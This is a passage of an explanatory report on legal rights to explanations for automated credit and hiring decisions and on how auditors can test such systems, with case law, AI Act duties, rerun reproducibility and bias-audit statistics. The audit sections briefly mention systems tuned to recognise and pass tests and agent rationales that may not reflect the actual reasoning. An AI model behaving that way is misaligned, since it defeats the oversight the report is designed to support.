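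The court was also concerned about what would happen if the credit agency were not treated as making a decision. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, a law firm's summary, explains that the applicant could not then have claimed the information from the agency. The lender might have owed it to her, but lenders generally don't have it.

SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sent to another. A court might well apply the same reasoning to a score that a bank's own software shows to its loan officers, but the judgment doesn't settle that. The bank's logs would then be important evidence. If the officers had confirmed 985 of the software's 1,000 recommended refusals, usually within a minute of opening the file, the bank would struggle to show that its officers were making the decisions.

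Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it in a package of changes to EU data law.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused to give a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic involved. D&B went to court, claiming that it did not have to disclose more than it already had because of a trade secret.

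What it had disclosed was not much use. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information she received, including a score, showed very good credit standing. A federal court ruled against D&B in 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought D&B had explained enough. CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what D&B should give her. According to the expert, she needed at least:

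- the personal data that D&B had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. With all this, CK would have had something close to the one-page scorecard in the loan example and a sample of other people's results.

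The CJEU agreed that she had a "genuine right to an explanation". A company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Having a complex model doesn't excuse it from this duty. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy the duty. They suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

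This means that some transparency features are not sufficient explanations. If a bank sent the applicant its agent's full trace, that would not be enough, because the trace is a detailed description of the steps. The agent's half-page explanation is short and readable, but it is also insufficient if it doesn't describe the principles "actually applied", and the bank cannot confirm that it does.

A counterfactual from the scorecard would work much better. The bank could write: "If your debts had been below 16,000 euros, you would have scored 621 points. We lend from 620." The applicant knows that she owes 12,400 euros, so she would see at once that the bank had the wrong figure. "Existing debt too high" gives her no figure to compare with her own. She can also demand a copy of the data under the GDPR's general right of access, which lets people check that data about them is correct.

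The judgment leaves two problems open. It doesn't specify which counterfactual a company should give, so the bank could pick a convenient one, as Bob did with Alice. The scorecard covers only one stage of the bank's decision. A score of 621 would have taken the applicant past the cut-off, but the scorecard doesn't show what the agent would then have recommended or what the officer would have done.

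### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A company that believes its explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

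CK therefore might never see the formula, but a judge or regulator can. This is a sensible compromise because a regulator can test a model in ways that an applicant can't. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need from the company responsible for the data and from any company that processes it on its behalf, so an investigation of the loan could cover the vendor as well as the bank.

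But the compromise protects the applicant only if the authority tests what the company discloses. An official who reads a confidential description of the model and accepts it because it seems reasonable is relying on the company's word. The expert's list of other people's scores would have been more useful, because someone could recalculate several scores using the disclosed rule and check whether they match.

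### The AI Act and the 2026 delay

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems in high-risk areas. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) lists recruitment and credit scoring among these areas. The Act divides the duties between "providers", who are usually the vendors, and "deployers", the companies that use the systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
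| 12 | Vendor | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| 13 | Vendor | The deploying company must be able to interpret the output, with the help of written instructions |
| 14 | Vendor | People must be able to oversee the system, override it and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it |
| 26 | Deploying company | Assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell affected people that it uses the system |
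| 86 | Deploying company | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending EU regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on certain conditions, but the final text has fixed dates.

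It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on the plain wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027, though a careful bank would answer requests anyway.

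Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deploying companies written before the delay, explains that it also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. The loan officer's click would therefore not remove the applicant's right. The guide describes this right as cumulative with Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

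Existing products can probably meet much of Article 12, because many already record events. For lending and hiring systems, the article states the purpose of the logs but doesn't list the fields they must contain. It lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A vendor could therefore comply with a log that omits the version of the scoring model, even though an auditor would need that information.

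Some logs, such as NetSuite's log of requests from outside AI assistants, are available for only a few weeks, so a company that relied on them would have to copy them regularly to keep six months of records.

Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That qualifier gives vendors some discretion. A vendor whose agent produces only a written rationale could describe it as the explanation function, and the bank might pass the rationale on without learning whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. The experiments on over-reliance are discouraging for Article 14, because an explanation on the officer's screen often makes him no better at noticing errors.

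### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people in the US to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give its principal reasons, and telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. This duty applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

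The official commentary on Regulation B is more precise than anything in the GDPR. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. To find the main factors in a scoring system, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar.

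If the bank were American, this would limit its choice of reasons. One of the two named methods compares the applicant with the average, and neither compares her with the maximum score. A lender that used the maximum would have to show that its results were substantially similar to those of a named method, but for this applicant the two comparisons give different second reasons.

The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with a further assessment. The reasons have to come from the stage at which the applicant failed:

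- If the score alone caused the refusal, the reasons have to be factors from the scorecard.
- If she passed the score but failed the later assessment, they have to be factors from that assessment.
- If the score left her in a grey area and the lender refused her after a closer look, they have to come from both.

Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", so a language model that reads documents would probably qualify. The bank's logs can show which stage came first and whether the score of 583 alone decided the application. If it did, the bank can take accurate reasons from the scorecard. If the agent's assessment also counted, the bank needs the factors that the agent actually considered, and its only source for those is the half page, which doesn't mention the score.

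### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, addressed complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that lenders can't use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. The CFPB also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations.

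Under Circular 2023-03, lenders can't just tick the closest item on the standard checklist of reasons that many of them use. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

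The circulars interpreted lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons but did not create it, so the duty still applies. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation. The CFPB no longer has guidance telling lenders to validate reason codes produced with SHAP, but a lender could still lose a case if its codes are wrong.

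### Allegations and rulings in the Workday case

Job applicants in the US have no comparable right to reasons, so those who suspect an AI system rejected them unfairly have turned to other laws. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* reports that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and received each rejection within minutes.

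Workday calls the claims false. It told CNA that its technology looks only at qualifications (*Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*). A spokesperson also said that customers "maintain full control" of hiring (ITPro, *'The claims in the suit are false'*).

No court has decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings so far mostly concern which claims can go ahead. As Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a motion to dismiss asks whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim even if everything in their complaint were true. Judge Rita Lin's main rulings are these:

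- In 2024, she rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) gives the reason: employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.
- In May 2025, she let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for this conditional step as a "low bar".
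- In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law from people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out for signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

A hiring tool could accurately report "less continuous experience" as its main factor without revealing that an illness caused the employment gap. An auditor would have to submit pairs of similar applications with and without the gap, then check how the tool treats people with disabilities overall.

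Logs could help settle other disputes in the case. If they recorded when the software scored each applicant, when a recruiter first opened the application and when the employer rejected it, the court could use them to check Mobley's account of instant rejections and Workday's claim that its customers are in full control.

### Hidden scores at Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on 20 January 2026. This 1970 law also covers reports that companies compile about people for employers. An employer needs an applicant's permission to obtain such a report and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The applicant can then dispute errors.

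The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) summarises allegations that Eightfold compiled dossiers on applicants, including inaccurate or incomplete data from other sources, and gave each person a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5. According to the complaint, employers often discarded low-ranked candidates before anyone looked at their applications. The plaintiffs object to the secrecy, so they don't have to prove that the scores were biased.

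Eightfold denies this. Its spokesperson said it uses only information from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). The plaintiffs filed the case in a California state court, and it is now in federal court. In a July brief, the company argued that it makes software and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

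The court would have to decide whether the 1970 law covers an AI vendor's scores. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB suggested that hiring scores are likely to be consumer reports, but it withdrew that circular on the same day as the two on credit.

If the plaintiffs win, vendors like Eightfold may have to show applicants their profiles and scores. An applicant could then correct a wrong job title or add a missing degree. She still might not learn why the model gave her a 2 rather than a 4, because the law mainly concerns the report's accuracy.

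### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered teacher ratings that nobody outside the vendor could check. The school district used a statistical model from the software company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it could end a teacher's contract because of low scores. SAS treated the software as a trade secret, and the district didn't have the means to check the results.

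The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The court noted that errors could come from wrong data or faulty code, and that the teachers could not find either without more access. The model also compared teachers across the district, so a mistake about one teacher could change the scores of others. A teacher who checked all her own data would still not know whether her score was right.

The court let the teachers go to trial on their claim under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures when a public body takes away someone's job. It dismissed their other main claims. The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to end contracts because of scores that teachers could not verify.

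The decision was not a final judgment, and private banks don't owe applicants constitutional due process. Still, the court reasoned that SAS could keep its software secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. A regulator could treat a lender the same way, letting the vendor keep its model confidential but barring the lender from using it to refuse applicants until someone independent can check the refusals.

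### When the vendor has the model

Like the school district, many companies that deploy AI must answer for scores they cannot calculate themselves. The SCHUFA judgment partly solved this problem for credit agencies by making them answer directly to the people they score. But a vendor that only supplies software to a bank usually does not make the decision, so the bank will normally owe the explanation.

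The AI Act keeps this split between deployer and vendor. The guide by Agent Liability EU explains that a deploying company has to answer requests under Article 86, while the vendor only supplies information for the answer through its instructions. The developer of the underlying language model has had duties towards vendors since August 2025, but these concern general documentation about what the model can do. The bank cannot learn from the instructions or this documentation why the agent recommended refusing one applicant on 14 March.

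A bank can also take on the vendor's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that adapts a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use becomes that system's provider. If the bank had built its lending agent on a general platform such as Copilot Studio, it might have to comply with Articles 12, 13 and 14 from December 2027, even though it would know no more about the language model than before.

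Contracts can make the customer's position worse. The article on Mondaq describes a "liability squeeze", in which courts are widening vendors' responsibility while vendors' contracts shift the risk to customers. *Mobley* is an example of the courts' side of this, since Workday may be held liable for screening it did for employers. But a ruling against a vendor doesn't release the employer from liability or give it access to the model.

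### The refused loan under each law

The table shows how the main duties would apply to the loan if the bank used the one-page scorecard. No single applicant would have all these rights.

| Duty | Most useful output | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the logic (GDPR, Article 15) | A counterfactual from the scorecard | The effect of the agent and the officer |
| Give access to personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | The application form, the trace and the scoring model's inputs | Nothing, if the bank kept all three |
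| Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Logs showing the order of events, with the scorecard | How strongly the score and the half page influenced the officer |
| Keep logs for six months (AI Act, Article 26) | The trace and the bank's own log | Anything the software deletes before the bank copies it |
| Give the principal reasons (Regulation B) | Reason codes from the scorecard | Verified reasons for the agent's part, if the agent's assessment counted |

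Most of the explanations in this table come from the scorecard. If the bank used a model of 500 decision trees instead, it could still calculate counterfactuals by rerunning the model, but its reason codes would depend on SHAP and the settings the bank chose. If the agent made the decision without any score, the bank would have only the half page and whatever it could learn by rerunning the agent on altered files.

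A lawful explanation also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In the US, the reason "existing debt too high" could satisfy Regulation B even though the bank used the wrong debt figure, because the reason accurately names a factor that the bank scored.

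## What does an audit need beyond the vendor's screen?

To find an error like the wrong debt total, and to learn how many other applicants it affected, an auditor has to test the system itself. She needs access to it, records good enough to rerun old decisions, a large number of cases, and independence from the bank and the vendor.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit her own inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model uses to generate each word. White-box access covers all of a model's parameters and internal calculations, and lets the auditor train the model further to see what it can be made to do. Outside-the-box access provides information about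 how people built and used the system.

The vendor's screen gives an auditor less than any of these, because it shows results only for applications that real people happened to submit. At the bank, the levels would look like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Test applications to the scoring model and the agent | Whether changing one fact changes the result |
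| Grey-box | The agent's word probabilities | How close "refuse" came to "approve" |
| White-box | The parameters of both models | How the score adds up, and some of what the agent computes internally |
| Outside-the-box | The agent's instructions, training data, change logs, past decisions, the vendor's own test results | Whether the bank followed its rules, and where a fault came from |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is too weak for an audit. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor finds only the faults that her own inputs provoke and can't prove that there are no others. She can't test parts of the system separately, such as a filter between the model and the user. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system to pass them.

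*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more positive about black-box access and argues that every audit should have at least this much. Test queries show how the system behaves, work for any type of model, and carry less risk of leaks than deeper access.

The disagreement matters less for a lending agent than for a general chatbot. Casper and colleagues worry mostly about rare failures and hidden capabilities in general-purpose models, whereas the bank's agent does one job. Test queries and the bank's own records would probably answer most questions about the loan. Deeper access would matter most if the tests revealed a bias that nobody could explain.

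*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* calls even white-box access insufficient if nobody can vouch for the material the auditor receives. The vendor might hand over a newer scoring model than the one used to refuse the applicant. The auditor could check this by running a few hundred logged applications through the model she was given. If it returns the logged score for every application, including this applicant's 583, it is very likely the right model.

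Vendors object that deeper access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard:

- The vendor can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers and return only the results. She could develop them on a mock version of the model first.
- The auditor can work in a secure room at the vendor's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in a similar way.
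- Confidentiality agreements can bind the auditor, as they do in financial auditing.

They add that a company's employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit those employees. The remote option needs more work, because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters. An auditor could check a one-page scorecard in a meeting room in an afternoon, under a confidentiality agreement.

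### Rerunning an old decision

When repeating the refusal of 14 March, an auditor with access can easily reproduce the scorecard's result, because the same version with the same inputs returns 583 every time, but the agent may not give the same answer twice.

Random sampling is one reason the same prompt can produce different text. Setting the temperature to zero should prevent this by making the model always choose the most probable word. But *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd.

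The differences come from the way servers group requests into batches. The size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding, so the agent's answer can depend on how busy the server was. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this problem because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the sampling of words but not the arithmetic.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation has little effect on words with a probability close to 0 or 1, but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline refusals, the ones applicants have the most reason to contest, should therefore repeat less reliably than clear ones.

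Engineers can remove the variation with software that does the arithmetic the same way regardless of the batch. With this software, all of the 1,000 runs produced the same text. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem". But the software slows the model somewhat, and it works only on the same hardware with the same software versions, neither of which a bank controls when it uses a hosted model.

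*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) offers a more practical approach for hosted models. The software records everything that can vary, including each tool's result and the model's output. It can then rerun the ordinary code exactly and measure how often the model takes the same action. If the agent originally recommended refusal and did so in 46 of 50 reruns, the auditor would report a 92% match rate rather than claim to have reproduced the decision.

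Other obstacles have nothing to do with chance. The developer may update the language model without changing its name, or retire it, and the credit bureau may correct its data. To rerun the decision, the auditor needs a copy of everything that could have changed:

| What to store | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The application, the credit bureau's data and the documents the agent read | The sources may change or disappear |
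| The scoring model itself, its version number and the cut-off | Someone can recalculate the score |
| The agent's full instructions, the exact version of the language model, and its settings | The vendor or the developer may replace any of them |
| The result of every tool call | A rerun can use the data from that day, not today's |
| The agent's original output | It is the only evidence left once the developer retires the model |
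| Hardware and software versions, if the bank runs the model itself | Exact repetition depends on them |

A good trace contains several of these items, but probably not the scoring model. If the developer announces a retirement date for the language model, the bank should rerun any disputed cases before then.

### A paired test on the loan

Reruns also let the auditor change one fact and see whether the output changes. Suppose she suspects that the agent penalises parental leave. She prepares two versions of the applicant's file that differ only in the letter about the employment gap. In one, the gap was parental leave, and in the other it was a training course of the same length.

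She uses the corrected file, with debts of 12,400 euros and a score of 621, because the decision is close. The score of 583 in the file used on the day might lead the agent to recommend refusal almost every time, which would hide the effect of anything else.

She runs each version 100 times. The agent recommends refusal 38 times with parental leave and 21 times with the course, a difference of 17 percentage points. The uncertainty in that figure is about:

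1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 100) ≈ 0.12

So the real difference is probably between 5 and 29 points. She also runs the unchanged parental leave version another 100 times and gets 35 refusals, a difference of 3 points from the first 100, which gives her an idea of the system's ordinary variation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends against reporting effects smaller than the variation between identical runs. She would learn very little from a single run of each version. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites studies in which a model's accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs, even at temperature zero.

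This covers only one applicant. To find out whether the agent generally penalises parental leave, the auditor takes 400 past applications with a gap, makes both versions of each, and runs each version once:

| Result | Files |
| --- | --- |
| Refused in both versions | 150 |
| Approved in both versions | 214 |
| Refused only with parental leave | 27 |
| Refused only with the course | 9 |

The 364 files with the same result in both versions don't help the auditor detect a difference. If the reason for the gap didn't matter, the other 36 should split roughly evenly, like 36 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 9, in either direction, would then happen by chance in about one of every 250 such tests. The auditor would therefore have good evidence of a penalty without reading the agent's reasoning.

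She should use several wordings of each letter, because if the one about parental leave were longer or more apologetic, the agent might be reacting to the style. The test files should also look like ordinary applications and go through the same system as real ones, in case the vendor has tuned the software to recognise tests.

### How many files to read

Some faults, such as the repaid loan in the debt total, are ones an auditor would find by reading files, not by changing them. How many does she have to read? If a fault affects a share p of decisions at random, the chance of meeting at least one in n files is:

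1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1%, the chance reaches 95% at 299 files, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The number rises quickly for rarer faults:

| Share of decisions with the fault | Files needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At a fault rate of 1%, a bank that handles 2,000 applications a day would make about 20 faulty decisions each day. An officer who spot-checks ten files a month would need two and a half years to read 299 files.

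The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she notices it only half the time, she needs 598 files. She also needs to see the individual debts, because the half page on the officer's screen gives only a debt total of 21,400 euros. With only totals to go on, she could read every file the bank has and never notice that some of them include repaid loans.

It also assumes that the fault occurs at random, and software faults often don't. This one affects people who have paid off a loan. An auditor with searchable traces could search for files containing "repaid" and might find the error in the first one she opens. A random sample is better for estimating how common a fault is, or for finding one that nobody suspects.

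### New York City's law on hiring tools

A paired test can miss unfairness that arises indirectly, through other facts in the file. Two files with the same time in the job get the same score, even if scoring time in the job puts parents who have recently returned to work at a disadvantage. To find this, the auditor has to compare results for whole groups of real applicants.

New York City requires such a comparison for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers can't use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city doesn't approve auditors, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, says that auditors aren't independent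 if they work for the employer or vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company.

These audits center on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

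For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), written by employees of a company that performs these audits, argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, the ratio of women to men interviewed is 2 / 18, or 0.11.

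### What the published audits contain

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether it needs an audit. An employer needs one only if the tool's output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a human's conclusion, so two companies with identical software can have different duties.

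Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, from 44 reports. Many had serious gaps:

- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.
- In 86%, the researchers couldn't find the date on which the employer first used the tool, which the law requires.
- About 16% of the reports used test data in place of real applications. Some auditors had simply generated random scores.
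- Some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed in between.

Missing data can change the result. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose the tool also assessed 20 people whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this assumes an extreme case. When they assumed that the missing people resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

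An employer's audit may also contain little of that employer's own data, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that sets a much higher cut-off than the others could discriminate without it showing in the pooled figures.

### The State Comptroller's findings

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that auditors made to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

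Both teams had the same documents, so the comparison shows how much an audit depends on the reviewer. The department had an internal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither.

The city accepted most of the recommendations and has since become stricter about algorithms more broadly. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department announced a research and analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026. In October it proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer protection laws by blaming technology they relied on. Other states are giving more weight to notices than to audits. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes laws in Illinois and Connecticut that require employers to tell people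 about AI tools but don't require a bias audit.

### Who pays the auditor

Employers in New York hire their own auditors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* puts most third-party audits of algorithms in the same category, in which a separate organisation is paid by the company it audits. It reserves its top grade for auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than that company and have enforceable rights of access. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

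*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the companies that build the most advanced models, recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. A bank could adopt all of these measures without waiting for a law.

Using an AI model as the auditor creates a different kind of dependence. Suppose the agent fails to notice 10% of errors in loan files, and so does a model that checks its work. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 1% of the errors. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

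p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

With ρ = 0.5, that comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The bank would need to measure the correlation on files with known errors before relying on the second model, particularly if both models came from the same family.

Published research on AI audits doesn't yet provide much evidence about which practices work. More than 66% of the audits reviewed in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* were concepts or proposals, and the paper describes audits of combined systems as more like ordinary evaluations than formal audits.

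### Terms to put in the contract

*Null Compliance* notes that the employer has to get the audit done, but neither it nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* points out that no US federal statute excuses an employer from liability for discrimination on the grounds that a vendor made or influenced the decision.

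A company in this position has to obtain its rights from the vendor before it signs. For the lending software, the bank would need the contract to provide:

- a full export of the records for each decision, in a documented format, for as long as applicants can bring a claim
- notice before any change to the scoring model, the agent's instructions or the language model, and version numbers in every record
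- working copies of old scoring models for the same period, and early warning when a language model is due to retire
- a test system that behaves like the live one, with room for several thousand test applications and no right for the vendor to approve them
- the method, settings and seeds behind any computed explanation
- inspection of the scoring model, the agent's instructions and the vendor's own test results by an auditor whom the bank chooses, under a confidentiality agreement
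- a chance for the vendor to correct factual errors in the audit report, but no power to change its conclusions or withhold it from a regulator
- a deadline for fixing faults, and help with finding every past applicant they affected

The terms about the language model are the hardest to get, because the vendor rents that model from another company and can pass on only the rights it has. A small vendor is unlikely to persuade a large developer to keep an old model running for one bank. The vendor could instead build the agent on a downloadable model, and the bank could keep a copy of the exact version behind each decision.

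Before signing, the bank can test the vendor's promises by asking the vendor to pick a six-month-old decision in its demonstration system, rerun it, and then rerun it with one fact changed.
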